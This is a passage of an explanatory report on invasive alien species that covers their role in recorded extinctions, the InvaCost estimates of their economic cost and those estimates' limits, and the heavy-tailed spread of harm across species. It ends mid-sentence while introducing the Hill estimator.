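|---|---|---|
| Rats (all species) | 95 | 740 |
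| Domestic cat | 73 | 433 |
| Rosy wolfsnail | 43 | 83 |
| Goat | 25 | 352 |
| Domestic pig | 22 | 325 |
| Chytrid fungus | 9 | 414 |
| Brown treesnake | 7 | 50 or fewer |
| Nile perch | 5 or fewer | 79 |

"Extinct" here includes species that survive only in captivity. The rows overlap because rats and cats often reached the same islands and assessors listed both, so adding the 95 extinctions for rats to the 73 for cats would count some twice. Bacher and colleagues report that rodents and cats were involved in more than a third of extinctions.

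The proportion is higher for land vertebrates alone. Peh and Bird cite a 2016 study by Doherty and colleagues, which implicated introduced rodents and cats in 44% of modern bird, mammal and reptile extinctions. They also cite a 2011 review of cats on islands by Medina and colleagues, which put the contribution of cats alone at 14% or more.

Extinctions with only one cause are even more concentrated. About half of the 84 that Peh and Bird attribute to alien species alone were of molluscs, largely because of the rosy wolfsnail. People released it on many Pacific islands between the 1950s and the 1970s to control another alien, the giant African land snail. The wolfsnail also ate native snails, and eliminated 51 species of one family, the Partulidae, in less than ten years. Without molluscs, the share of recorded extinctions that alien species caused alone would fall from 9% to about 4%. Land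 snails aren't among the groups in Smith's main comparison, so the 16% in the IPBES summary leaves out the snails that the wolfsnail eliminated.

### Guam, the Galápagos and the chytrid fungus

Bacher and colleagues attribute only one global extinction to the brown treesnake, that of the Guam flycatcher, but the Red List links it to seven extinct species. The Red List total can include birds that survive only in captivity and species for which the snake was one of several threats. Either way, the treesnake counts once among alien species that have caused an extinction.

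In the Galápagos, the black rat (*Rattus rattus*) is the only documented cause of the extinction of two native rodents, the rice rats *Nesoryzomys darwini* and *Nesoryzomys indefessus*. Roy and colleagues note that both lived only in areas that are protected for conservation, which makes habitat loss a less likely explanation unless protection came after the extinctions. These records are unusually specific. The Red List links 95 extinctions to rats but does not name the rat species for 49 of them.

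The amphibian chytrid fungus (*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*) is the main exception to the island pattern. It infects a wide range of amphibians and now occurs in the Americas, Africa, western Europe, South-East Asia and Australia. The international trade in African clawed frogs for medical use probably helped spread it from the 1950s. The fungus has contributed to a severe worldwide decline in amphibians and has driven several species of harlequin toad (*Atelopus*) extinct in the mountains of Central America. Bacher and colleagues think these extinctions most likely happened because a warming climate had made the mountains more suitable for the fungus, so it isn't clear that the fungus would have killed off the toads without the warming.

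So far the fungus is linked to only nine extinctions, but the 414 threatened species suggest that this number could rise. *The threat of invasive species to IUCN-listed critically endangered species* (Dueñas et al., 2021) identifies it as the main threat to critically endangered amphibians. If a tenth of the 414 died out, the fungus would be linked to about 50 extinctions, more than the 43 that Smith found for the rosy wolfsnail. Classifying the fungus as an alien species also depends partly on judgement, because biologists still dispute where it came from, and the Red List has a separate code for diseases of unknown origin.

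A formal list of extinctions can omit many losses, such as those that followed the introduction of the Nile perch (*Lates niloticus*) to Lake Victoria. People introduced the perch to improve fishing, and the lake then lost about 300 species of cichlid fish that lived nowhere else, which Peh and Bird describe as the largest recent extinction of vertebrates. Nutrient pollution and overfishing made the losses worse. Yet Smith linked the perch to 79 threatened species and at most five extinct ones, and Bacher and colleagues count only 45 fish extinctions worldwide with any alien species as a cause. Some of the 300 species may survive in small numbers. IUCN may not have assessed others, or may be waiting for firmer evidence that they are gone. Adding all 300 to the 2017 edition's 935 extinctions would raise the share involving an alien species from 32% to about 49%.

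### Alien and native species as causes

Some ecologists argue that where a species comes from is irrelevant, because native species can also multiply and do great damage. In the 2017 edition of the Red List, alien species were among the listed causes of 300 extinctions (261 animals and 39 plants), while native species were among the causes of 28 (21 animals and seven plants). This comparison slightly understates the difference, because it counts harmful organisms of unknown origin as native.

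The difference is even clearer for extinctions with a single listed cause. Alien species were the only listed cause of 126 extinctions, while native species were never the only listed cause. The 28 extinctions that involved a native species had 2.6 other kinds of threat on average, compared with 1.0 for those that involved an alien species. Alien species were also listed for 19 of those 28 extinctions.

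A native species can become destructive after people disturb its ecosystem. Sea urchins contributed to the extinction of Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, but only because hunters had killed the sea otters that preyed on them. The urchins then multiplied and destroyed much of the kelp that the sea cows ate.

Alien species are harder to rank against hunting or farming, because the order depends on which groups and which edition of the list one uses. In the 2017 edition, alien species came first for animals, with 33% of extinctions compared with 19% for hunting and harvesting. For plants they were only just ahead, at 25.5% to 23.5%. An earlier tally of extinct plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals had put alien species second overall, although they ranked first for vertebrates.

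The ranking is also different for species that are still alive. Smith found that alien species affect 25.5% of threatened species in the fully assessed groups, compared with 68.5% for biological resource use, 63.5% for agriculture and 34.9% for building development. This may be because the island species most vulnerable to rats and cats have already died out. If so, the share of past extinctions involving alien species would be a poor guide to the future share, though the chytrid fungus is a reason not to rely on this explanation.

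### The dispute over attribution

In a 2004 paper, *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, the ecologists Gurevitch and Padilla questioned whether the evidence supported the usual claim that they are. The evidence is hard to interpret mainly because alien species and other threats tend to occur together. Clearing a forest destroys birds' nesting sites and also makes it easier for rats and weeds to move in. If a bird then disappears, an assessor may list both habitat loss and rats, but the Red List cannot show whether the bird would have survived with only one of them. The rats might have been what ecologists call passengers, species that benefit from a change without driving it, or they might have killed the last birds in a population that was already too small to survive.

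The historical evidence is often too weak to show whether an alien species caused an extinction. Biologists have followed few species from the arrival of an invader to extinction, and many island birds vanished soon after people landed with rats, cats, livestock and axes together. Peh and Bird cite an estimate that the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions. The 2017 Red List gives causes for about half, so its assessors may list a threat on weaker evidence than a sceptic would accept.

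In 2005, Clavero and García-Berthou replied to Gurevitch and Padilla after re-examining the causes of each extinction in the same data. They found that alien species were involved in a much larger share. The results differ so much because many Red List entries are incomplete, and researchers can either count a species with no recorded cause as an extinction that didn't involve alien species or leave it out of the calculation.

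The comparison with native species also suggests that alien species are not mostly passengers, present during extinctions but not causing them. If they were, assessors might be expected to list them alongside many other threats, as they do with native species, but they often list alien species alone. This evidence is only as reliable as the assessors' judgement, and the same specialists supplied the information on both alien and native species. A biologist who already regards rats as destructive may stop looking for other causes after finding evidence of rats.

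Studies of living species avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare invaded sites with uninvaded ones, or the same site before and after an invasion. Bacher and colleagues report that the review by Dueñas and colleagues, which drew on such studies, confirmed the Red List's indication that alien species strongly affect threatened species. The review found that invasive species threaten 14% of critically endangered land vertebrates, and 28% of those on islands. This is good evidence that alien species can push native ones towards extinction even after allowing for other threats, but it can't establish what caused earlier extinctions, such as that of a bird last seen in 1850.

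Peh and Bird propose using structural equation models, a statistical method for separating a factor's direct effect from its indirect effects through other factors. Such a model could estimate, for example, how much of a bird's decline is due to rats and how much to the forest clearance that let the rats in. It would need repeated measurements of the birds, the rats and the forest. Researchers can collect these for threatened species, but it is too late to collect them for most extinct ones.

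In Smith's fully assessed groups, alien species were the only listed cause of 16% of extinctions, one of several listed causes of about 41%, and not listed for the other 43%. If the listings are right, between 16% and 57% of these extinctions would not have happened without alien species. Where the share falls in that range depends on how many of the 41% would have happened anyway because of hunting or habitat loss.

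## What invasions cost in money

Biological invasions cost at least $1.288 trillion between 1970 and 2017, an average of about $27 billion a year, according to published estimates. Only about 2.6% of established alien species have any recorded cost. Both figures are based on InvaCost, a public database of cost estimates from journals, government reports and other documents. Cost estimates can include harm that extinction counts miss, such as damage to crops, buildings and health, but only where someone has estimated the cost.

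### How an estimate enters InvaCost

In *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* (2020), Diagne, Leroy and colleagues describe how they built the first version of the database. They searched Web of Science (an index of academic journals), Google Scholar and Google for documents about both invasions and economics. The Web of Science search alone returned 16,875 records, of which 1,333 looked relevant. They also followed references in the documents they found, and asked specialists for material on Russia and China, on which they had found little online.

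The team included documents in English or French, the languages it could read, that contained at least one cost estimate for invasive species alone. For example, it excluded figures for all crop pests unless the source separated native from alien species. Diagne and colleagues call a species invasive if it has spread, whether or not it causes harm, but every species in the database has some recorded cost. The first version held 2,419 estimates from 849 documents, covering 343 species and 90 countries.

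The team then converted each estimate to US dollars at 2017 prices:

Cost in 2017 dollars = (cost in local currency / exchange rate) × (US consumer prices in 2017 / US consumer prices in the year of the estimate)

Suppose a government report finds that an alien beetle cost a country's fruit growers 32 million euros from 2001 to 2005, at 2005 prices. If a dollar was worth 0.8 euros in 2005, that is $40 million. If American prices then rose by 25% up to 2017, it becomes $50 million at 2017 prices. Dividing that by five years gives an entry of $10 million a year.

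The 2020 description calculates duration as the last year minus the first. For the beetle, this gives four years instead of the correct five, which would make the cost $12.5 million a year. The team's later analysis fixes this by adding one to the difference.

The beetle entry is also labelled "observed", because the growers actually lost the money. If the report had also predicted losses in a region the beetle hadn't reached, those would be a separate entry labelled "potential". The growers' losses count as "damage", whereas spending on traps or border inspections would count as "management". A third label shows whether a figure comes directly from field information or was extrapolated with a model.

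The reliability label is based on the type of source and whether its method is explained. Peer-reviewed articles and official reports automatically count as "high", so the beetle report would too. Other documents count as "high" only if they explain their method, and documents the team couldn't obtain count as "low". Diagne and colleagues say they were not judging whether an estimate was realistic, so a poor estimate in a journal can rank above a good one in a consultant's report that doesn't explain its method.

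The database also converts costs by purchasing power, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others. Market exchange rates make losses in poor countries look smaller, because wages and prices there are usually lower. But the team used market rates for its global total because it could convert 2,416 entries that way and only 2,126 by purchasing power.

### The total for 1970 to 2017

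*High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* (Diagne, Leroy and colleagues, 2021) adds up 1,319 cost estimates, for a total of $1.288 trillion over 48 years, or $26.8 billion a year. These are just over half of the original set. The paper leaves out 539 potential costs, 531 costs of low reliability and a few entries with no known starting year.

Average reported costs varied widely by decade. They were $0.7 billion a year in the 1970s, $1.2 billion in the 1980s, $20.3 billion in the 1990s and $83.3 billion in the 2000s, then fell to $29.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2017. The 2000s account for $833 billion, or 65% of the total.

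Diagne and colleagues think most of the fall after 2010 is due to publication delay, because a loss can take several years to appear in print. So they fitted several statistical models to the yearly costs, leaving out the most recent years, which had the least complete data. They estimated that costs more than tripled each decade and reached between $46.8 billion and $162.7 billion in 2017. The paper's summary says the cost "could reach" $162.7 billion, the top of that range and 3.5 times the bottom.

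The 2017 figure is weak evidence that costs were still rising after 2010, because the team had assumed that costs would either rise or level off. They based this on the growing number of alien species, and they took a falling curve as a sign of missing data. The assumption may well be right, but the models can't confirm it.

The paper also suggests that the same trend would bring annual costs into the trillions over the coming decade, but tripling its figure of $162.7 billion gives only about $490 billion by 2027. In its methods section, the paper warns against using the models for forecasts.

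The estimate depends far more on how long recurring costs are assumed to last. More than half of the entries lacked a start or end year, so the team had to assume one. If a source didn't say how long a recurring cost lasted, they counted it for only one year. When they instead assumed that every such cost continued until 2017, the estimate for that year rose 33-fold to $5.4 trillion. The single-year estimate is probably too low, because a pest that damages crops one year usually does so the next. But the higher figure probably overestimates the cost, since it includes damage from species that people may have controlled or eradicated long before 2017.

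### The IPBES figure for 2019

IPBES puts the global cost for 2019 at more than $423 billion. Because the $1.288 trillion total accumulated over 48 years, the comparable figure from Diagne and colleagues is their modelled range for 2017. The top of that range is less than half the IPBES figure.

Growth in costs between 2017 and 2019 explains only part of the difference. Roy and colleagues report that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. At that rate, $162.7 billion in 2017 would grow to about $215 billion in 2019, roughly half of the IPBES figure.

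The rest of the increase probably comes from the data. The IPBES summary does not show how the figure was calculated, but it most likely comes from a similar trend fitted to a later and much larger version of InvaCost. The database has since grown from 2,419 entries to more than 13,000, partly because contributors added material in other languages. If that explanation is right, much of the jump from $163 billion to $423 billion reflects costs that people had already paid but the first version had missed. Roy and colleagues grade the $423 billion figure "established but incomplete" and think it is likely to be a gross underestimate.

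### Projecting costs to countries without records

Most entries in InvaCost come from rich countries, so a species that lives in both the United States and India may have a recorded cost only in the United States. *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) estimates these missing costs for 162 species. It includes only species with reliable, observed costs for at least one whole country, and projects costs only to countries where the species is known to live.

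They first estimated how much of each country suits each species by comparing where the species occurs with climate, terrain and road density. They then adjusted that area for the time since the species arrived, using an S-shaped curve.

The next step was to scale the known costs to the new country. One of their two models does this with ratios. Reduced to two of its four factors, it is:

Cost in new country = cost in recorded country × (ratio of GDPs)^a × (ratio of farmland areas)^b

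Each ratio is the new country's value divided by the recorded country's. The full model also uses population and the suitable area. The exponents a and b come from countries with records, and an exponent of zero would mean the factor makes no difference.

Suppose a weed has a recorded cost of $40 million in one country, and a second country has a quarter of the GDP and half the farmland. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the GDP ratio halves the cost and the farmland ratio halves it again, so the model predicts $10 million. If several countries have recorded costs, the model averages the predictions from each. Soto and colleagues combined these results with those of a second model, a regression on similar factors, giving more weight to whichever fitted the data better.

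The corrected version of the paper puts the cost of the 162 species from 1960 to 2022 at $784.24 billion, or $12.45 billion a year, which is about six times the recorded $126.81 billion. This total is lower than the $1.288 trillion from Diagne and colleagues because it covers far fewer species and includes only costs that a source gives for a single species in a whole country.

A much higher multiple still circulates. Scimex's *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher*, a news summary of the uncorrected paper, gives an increase of 1,600% and a cost of $35 billion a year. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain puts Europe's share of the costs at 71%, whereas the corrected share is 27%. The corrected paper still contains two figures that don't match its own totals, a "17-fold" discrepancy and costs "518 times higher".

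The method's main assumption is that a species does similar damage in countries with and without cost records, once the models adjust for the size of the economy, farmland and the other factors. This could easily be wrong, because researchers are more likely to estimate a cost where a species is causing obvious trouble, so the countries with records may be the worst affected. Soto and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that estimates from developed countries may not apply to poorer ones.

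The better of the two models accounts for only 52% of the variation in damage costs, and neither accounts for more than 26% of the variation in management costs. For a few small economies, including Dominica and Kiribati, the projected cost exceeds annual GDP. The uncertainty range for the global total is $228 billion to $5,025 billion.

Even the low end of that range is 1.8 times the recorded cost. The records almost certainly omit a great deal in Africa and in Asia, where the projection raises damage costs from $5 billion to $151 billion. It is still unclear whether the true multiple for these species is two, six or 20.

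### Damage and management

All of these studies find that invaders cost far more in damage than people spend on managing them.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Damage per $1 of management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagne and colleagues, reported costs | 1970–2017 | $1,288 billion | $13 |
| Diagne and colleagues, modelled | 2017 only | $47–163 billion | not given |
| Roy and colleagues | 2019 only | over $423 billion | $11.50 |
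| Soto and colleagues, recorded costs of 162 species | 1960–2022 | $127 billion | $13 |
| Soto and colleagues, with projected costs | 1960–2022 | $784 billion | $17 |

The IPBES ratio comes from its split of costs into 92% damage and 8% management. Most or all of the rows draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The $13 in the first row is also less certain than it appears, because Diagne and colleagues couldn't assign about $330 billion of the costs to either damage or management. They assigned $892 billion to damage and $66 billion to management. The ratio of damage to management would be 18 to one if the unassigned costs were all damage, but little more than two to one if they were all management. The management figure is probably too low, because reports rarely include the salaries of permanent staff.

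Diagne and colleagues take the gap as a reason to spend more on prevention and early control. That may be good advice, but the gap alone doesn't support it. A country that loses $13 million a year to a weed and spends $1 million on spraying might save nothing by spending another million, because the weed may already be too widespread to control. The same million might have eradicated the weed when it grew in a single valley.

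Soto and colleagues' results on timing are more useful here. They found a lag of about 46 years between a species' introduction and the peak of its damage costs, but no such lag for management spending. So there is often a long period when the damage is still small and action is possible. The lag also means that species introduced since about 1980 may not yet have reached their full cost.

Damage is a better measure of severity than management spending, which depends on what people fear and can afford as well as on what the species does. Roy and colleagues report that 45% of countries don't invest in managing invasions at all, but that doesn't mean the invasive species there are harmless.

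### Species with no recorded cost

The later version of InvaCost that Soto and colleagues used includes 954 species, or 2.6% of the 37,000 established alien species. By comparison, 9.4% have any documented effect on nature or people. The 2.6% is approximate, because some of the 954 may have only potential costs.

The first version of the database covered 343 species, or 0.9%. The share has almost tripled since 2020. The main reason must be that researchers found or published more estimates, because several hundred species can hardly have begun to cost money in those few years. The database is probably still missing the costs of many other species.

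Some gaps are geographical. In the 2021 analysis, 79% of the data came from North America, Europe and Oceania. Others depend on the kind of organism. Plants make up more than half of all established alien species, but they account for only $8.9 billion of the $591 billion that Diagne and colleagues could assign to plants, invertebrates or vertebrates. The researchers attribute this to a lack of data. In the projections by Soto and colleagues, 70 plant species account for $254 billion, about a third of the total, although that figure is subject to all the uncertainty of the method.

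Invasions also cause losses that nobody pays for. The power cuts caused by the brown treesnake on Guam can be priced because businesses lost output. The Guam flycatcher had no market value, so its extinction would add to the total only if someone had surveyed people about what they would have paid to keep it. Such surveys exist for some native species, but economists disagree about how to do them, and some people reject pricing nature at all. InvaCost contains few of these estimates, partly because its search terms didn't cover them, so an invader can cause a global extinction without appearing in the database.

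The other 36,000 species probably cost less on average than the recorded ones, because researchers tend to study species that cause problems. The 2.6% is a minimum, like the documented share of harmful species, and it is little help in estimating how many species have a large cost.

### Benefits left out of the total

InvaCost records the costs of alien species but not their benefits. The ecologist Demetrio Boltovskoy and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper, *Misleading estimates of economic impacts of biological invasions*, that this omission inflates the total and can mislead governments about where to spend money. They also object to counting the cost of unnecessary control campaigns, but removing all management spending would lower the global IPBES total by only 8%.

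The omission of benefits could matter much more. People introduced many alien species on purpose, for timber, food or sport, and some still support industries. The Nile perch, for example, supports an export fishery on Lake Victoria, but the income from it would not reduce the perch's costs in InvaCost.

When they introduced the database, Diagne and colleagues said they left out benefits because estimates of them were relatively few and outside its scope, and suggested that benefits "might constitute a twin project". Their 2021 paper accepts that some invaders have neutral or positive effects on local economies. Roy and colleagues defend separate accounting for different reasons, arguing that benefits don't undo the harm, and that they often go to a few people or industries while many others bear the harm.

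Both sides have a point. The gross cost of $423 billion is the right measure of how much damage invaders do, since a thriving fishery elsewhere does not compensate a farmer who loses a crop to an alien weed. But estimating what the world would gain if every invasive species disappeared would require subtracting their benefits, and nobody has a global figure for those.

### Extrapolated and repeated figures

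Earlier global estimates had a reputation for extrapolating too far from a few numbers. The best known came from the ecologist David Pimentel and colleagues in 2001. Diagne and colleagues cite critiques of it by Perrings and by Holmes, and present InvaCost as an improvement because it relies on documented costs rather than hypothetical calculations.

The filters behind the $1.288 trillion figure don't remove every extrapolated estimate. The first version of the database contained 292 of them, 12% of its entries. The 2021 analysis excluded costs labelled "potential" or "low reliability", but not those labelled "extrapolation". If a published article scaled up the damage measured on a few farms to a whole country where the pest already lived, the result could count as both observed and reliable.

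Totals can also count the same damage more than once. Suppose one report estimates that a beetle did $100 million of damage in a country, and another estimates $30 million for one of its provinces in the same year. Adding the two counts the province twice. Diagne and colleagues removed obvious duplicates but warn that overlapping entries may remain and that users should not simply add up the columns. They repeat the warning in their 2021 paper and acknowledge that some of the underlying estimates come from questionable methods.

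Diagne and colleagues reply that their total is still conservative, because they discarded almost half of the entries and because most costs are never published. This is a reasonable defence of the total as a rough order of magnitude, which is how they ask readers to treat it, but it doesn't quite justify calling the total a "minimum". The total omits some costs and inflates others, and nobody has measured either error. The omissions are probably larger, judging by how quickly the totals have grown as researchers have added data.

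### Rising costs or rising study effort

The threefold rise per decade is the least certain of the main findings, because reported cost depends on both the true cost and the share of it that people report. If the true cost doubles in a decade and the reported share grows by half, the reported cost triples (2 × 1.5 = 3). It would also triple if the true cost stayed the same and the reported share tripled.

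Diagne and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that it "currently remains impossible to disentangle" rising costs from increased publication. They answer that the sums are enormous either way. This is a fair defence of the total, but it doesn't show how much of the upward trend is real.

Some of the increase is probably real, because trade has grown, bringing in more alien species, and there are more farms and buildings for them to damage. The team's separate models also show damage costs rising about sixfold per decade and management costs less than twofold. If growing interest in invasions had raised the reporting of both equally, the rates should have been closer. But economists may have become more interested in estimating damage, while agencies had always kept records of what they spent.

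A better test would be to track the costs of the same species in the same countries, using the same method, for several decades. Without such data, it's impossible to tell from the growth rate whether a typical invader has become more costly, or even whether the world's losses have grown faster than its economy.

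## How unevenly harm is spread across species

Domestic cats and black rats account for about half of the recorded cost of the 162 invasive species that Soto and colleagues studied. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. With such a distribution, the expected loss from a new species can be many times the typical loss, and it depends mostly on a few extreme cases that researchers seldom observe.

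### Concentration in the cost records

The supplement by Soto and colleagues lists the costs recorded in InvaCost for each species from 1960 to 2022. Cats account for $41.3 billion of the $126.8 billion total, and black rats for $23.9 billion. The ten costliest species account for 80% of the total, and the costliest 16, a tenth of the species, account for 91%. The 81 species with the lowest costs account for about 0.06%. The lowest recorded cost is $30, for Japanese honeysuckle.

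The larger data set behind the $1.288 trillion total looks less concentrated, partly because many of its costs aren't assigned to a single species. Schlesinger's *Costs of invasive species* lists the data set's three largest entries as mosquitoes at about $150 billion, rats at $67 billion and cats at $52 billion. Together they make up 21% of the total, or 46% of the $591 billion that Diagne and colleagues could assign to a broad group of organisms. Some entries combine several species, so the share of any single species is smaller.

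National records can be even more lopsided. *Economic costs of biological invasions in the United Kingdom* (Cuthbert, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) reports that the European rabbit alone accounts for 62% of the costs that sources attribute to particular species. Four species (the rabbit, Japanese knotweed, the rock pigeon and the brown rat) account for 90%. Of the species with any recorded cost, 83% contribute less than 1% each.

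The pattern also appears within groups of related animals. *Global economic costs of herpetofauna invasions* attributes 96% of the costs of invasive amphibians to the American bullfrog, and more than 99% of the costs of invasive reptiles to the brown treesnake. Both totals include predicted costs as well as money already lost.

All of these figures come from versions of InvaCost, so they share its gaps and errors.

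### Two kinds of heavy tail

Two curves often serve as models of heavy-tailed data. One is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. If m is the smallest possible cost, then for any larger cost x:

Share of species that cost more than x = (m / x)^α

A smaller exponent α (alpha) means a heavier tail. If α is 1, a tenth of the species that exceed $10 million also exceed $100 million, a tenth of those exceed $1 billion, and the same proportion holds for every further tenfold increase.

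The other is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. It tends to arise when a cost is the product of many independent factors, such as the area a weed covers, its density and the value of the crop. Its two parameters are the median and σ (sigma), which measures spread.

The two curves can look almost the same where most of the data lie but diverge at much larger values. The table compares a lognormal curve (median $1 million, σ = 2) with a Pareto curve (α = 1.1).

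| Species that cost more than | Share that also cost ten times as much, lognormal | Same share, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| $100 million | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| $1 billion | 0.7% | 7.9% |

A researcher with cost data on a few dozen species, nearly all of them below $100 million, would struggle to tell these curves apart. But a species that has already cost $1 billion is about ten times as likely to pass $10 billion under the Pareto curve.

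The Pareto curve also gives a simple formula for concentration. The species that cost more than x make up a fraction p = (m / x)^α of all species. If α is above 1, they hold a fraction (m / x)^(α − 1) of the total cost. Eliminating x gives:

Share of the total held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

For the top 1% of species, p is 0.01. At α = 1.1, the exponent is 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091, and 0.01^0.091 is 0.66, so the top 1% account for about 66% of the total harm. At α = 1.5, the exponent is 0.333 and their share is about 22%, so a modest change in α changes the share by a factor of three.

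*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula for wealth and finds that the richest 20% of Americans should own about 86% of it. The paper's exponent of 2.1 corresponds to an α of 1.1 here, because the paper's exponent describes how common each value is, while α describes how many values exceed a given one.

### The median species and the expected loss

The median cost among the 162 species is $5.35 million, while the mean is $783 million, or 146 times as much. If many governments each drew ten of these species at random, the expected cost for each government would be $7.8 billion. But 88% of the draws would include neither the cat nor the black rat, and those draws would cost $3.9 billion on average. Most governments would therefore face costs below the expected $7.8 billion, while a few would face far higher costs.

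The gap between the median and the mean is wider across all established alien species. About 97% of them have no recorded cost, so the median recorded cost is zero. The mean is about $35 million per species over 48 years, based on a total of $1.288 trillion and 37,000 species.

In a Pareto distribution, the median carries almost no information about the mean. The formulas are:

Median = m × 2^(1/α)

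Mean = m × α / (α − 1), if α is above 1

With m at $1 million, lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median from $1.6 million to $1.9 million and the mean from $3 million to $11 million. At α = 1.01, the median is $2 million and the mean is $101 million. Two groups of invasive species could therefore have similar median damage but differ thirtyfold in average damage.

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Each step up the scale adds at least as much to the average as the step before, because the costs grow at least as fast as the species become rarer. The average of a sample therefore never converges, and it tends to rise as researchers add species, mainly because of the occasional new extreme. *Power-laws in economy and finance* gives the rule that the ratio of the largest value to the median grows in proportion to N^(1/α), where N is the number of cases. At α = 0.8, the largest value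 in a list ten times as long would be about 18 times as high.

Nuclear accidents may be an example. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) puts α for their costs at 0.5 to 0.6. At those values, the largest event accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total, or 40% to 50%. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but at σ = 3 the mean is 90 times the median.

### Forest insects in the United States

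Most cost studies add up the available estimates and treat species without one as costing nothing. Aukema, Leung and colleagues (2011), in *Economic Impacts of Non-Native Forest Insects in the Continental United States*, instead tried to estimate the costs of every established species in one group, including those no economist had studied.

They began with a list of 455 alien insects that feed on trees or other plants in American forests. Most had caused no detectable damage, and only 62 had noticeably harmed living trees. The team sorted the insects by how they feed, which gave 71 borers (insects that tunnel into wood or the living tissue under the bark), 192 sap feeders, 155 foliage feeders and 37 others.

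The team made a full cost estimate for only three species, the most damaging in each of the main groups. These "poster pests", as the team called them, were the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees; the hemlock woolly adelgid, a sap feeder; and the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip leaves. For each one, the team modelled a ten-year period and estimated federal spending, local government spending, household spending, lost property value and lost timber. They did not add these costs together because some overlap. For example, a dead tree can lower the price of a house and also cost its owner money to remove.

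To cover the remaining species, they assumed that the costs in each group follow a smooth curve, with many species causing low costs and few causing high ones. They didn't know where each species fell on the curve, but they could count how many had low, intermediate or high impact. Experts set the boundary between low and intermediate impact, and the cost of the poster pest set the one between intermediate and high.

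They considered 39 families of curves and kept the gamma, the Weibull, the lognormal and a power function. They used Bayesian methods to calculate how probable each version of each curve was, given the counts. They then averaged over all versions and families, so the results would reflect uncertainty about the curve's shape as well as its parameters. Moving the experts' boundary across two orders of magnitude made little difference.

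The table gives the results for local government spending, in 2009 dollars per year. The last column is a rough check that doesn't require fitting a curve.

| Group | Species | Cost of worst pest | Estimated cost of whole group | Chance that the next species is as bad as the worst | Check: 1 / (species + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borers | 71 | $850 million | $1,700 million | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Sap feeders | 192 | $66 million | $170 million | 1.1% | 0.5% |
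| Foliage feeders | 155 | $50 million | $170 million | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The emerald ash borer accounts for half of the estimated cost of all 71 borers, the worst sap feeder for 39% of its group's cost, and the worst foliage feeder for 29%. These shares are large even though the totals include an allowance for species without cost estimates.

The next borer to establish had an estimated 3.4% chance of doing at least as much damage as the emerald ash borer, with a 90% range of 0.43% to 7.2%. If each new borer has a chance p of doing that much damage, the chance that at least one of n new borers does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aukema and colleagues put the risk over ten years at 32%, which corresponds to about 11 new borers. With 11 new borers, the risk would be 5% at the bottom of the range for p and 56% at the top.

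The check in the last column assumes that new borers come from the same distribution as the 71 already established. If one more arrives, each of the 72 is equally likely to be the worst, so the new one has a 1 in 72 chance, or 1.4%, whether the distribution is Pareto, lognormal or anything else. If 11 more arrive, the chance that one of them is the worst of the 82 is 11/82, or 13%.

The fitted chances are more than twice as high as the check in all three groups. The most likely reason is that each group has only one species at the top, which makes the result sensitive to the Bayesian analysis's starting assumptions. The check could also be too low, because some recently arrived borers may not have caused their worst damage yet. Either way, 1% to 3% per new borer seems reasonable, and the 32% over ten years is probably towards the high end.

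### Losses beyond the worst case so far

The group totals from Aukema and colleagues include no pest costlier than the worst so far. That makes sense for species already in the country, but a future arrival could be worse. In *Pathway-level risk analysis*, Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014) therefore extended the curve for borers past the cost of the emerald ash borer, using the power function, which they describe as the most likely of the curves.

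They estimated that an average borer costs $34 million a year in lost timber profits and property value. The earlier totals for those losses average about $14 million per borer. Part of the difference may come from using one curve instead of an average of four, but much of it probably comes from allowing for pests worse than any Americans have experienced.

Leung and colleagues used this figure to assess ISPM 15, an international rule that requires exporters to treat wooden pallets and crates so that insects don't travel in them. Treatment initially cost an estimated $437 million, far more than one average borer costs in a year. But over decades the rule prevents many arrivals, each of which would have kept causing damage.

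With all the uncertainties included, the rule's mean net benefit to the United States by 2050 was $9.2 billion, while the median was $0.5 billion. The rule would seem barely worth having if judged by the median alone, and it paid for itself in only 53% of the simulations. Its value comes mainly from the minority of cases in which it keeps out a very destructive species, which is why Leung and colleagues compare it to insurance.

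The result also depends on how fast insects arrive. The mean fell to a loss of $2.2 billion when the team assumed that arrivals grow at a constant rate, as the past century's records suggest, rather than in line with imports. A heavy tail makes prevention more valuable, but a particular measure may still not be worth its cost.

### Unreliable estimates at the top

How heavy a tail looks depends on its largest values, which are often among the least reliable in the invasion records. *Massive yet grossly underestimated global costs of invasive insects* traces the figure for the costliest insect, the Formosan subterranean termite, to one earlier study's estimate of more than $30.2 billion a year. That estimate relied on an unsourced figure for the United States, a personal communication about repairs in New Orleans, and an untested assumption that the United States bears half of the global cost.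 Soto and colleagues list $2.7 billion for the same termite in total from 1960 to 2022.

Rats are just as hard to rank. Their cost is $67 billion in the data set from Diagne and colleagues, about 19 times the $3.6 billion that *Economic costs of invasive rodents worldwide* gives for all invasive rodents after stricter filtering. The muskrat ranks first in that paper, at $378 million.

Cost estimates for the brown treesnake differ even more. Its cost is $10.3 billion in the study of reptiles and amphibians, which includes predicted costs, but $1.4 million in the list from Soto and colleagues. The lower figure is less than the cost of four months of the power cuts on Guam. Soto and colleagues included only whole-country costs, which presumably excluded most of the known costs of a snake on a small island.

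Recorded costs seem to be very uneven across species whichever filter researchers apply. But the filter can change which species ranks first and by how much, so we can be much more confident that a few invaders are very costly than about which one is the worst.

### Estimating a tail from a handful of species

Even if every figure were accurate, there would be too few species at the top to measure α well. A standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the k largest values and compares each with the next one down the list:

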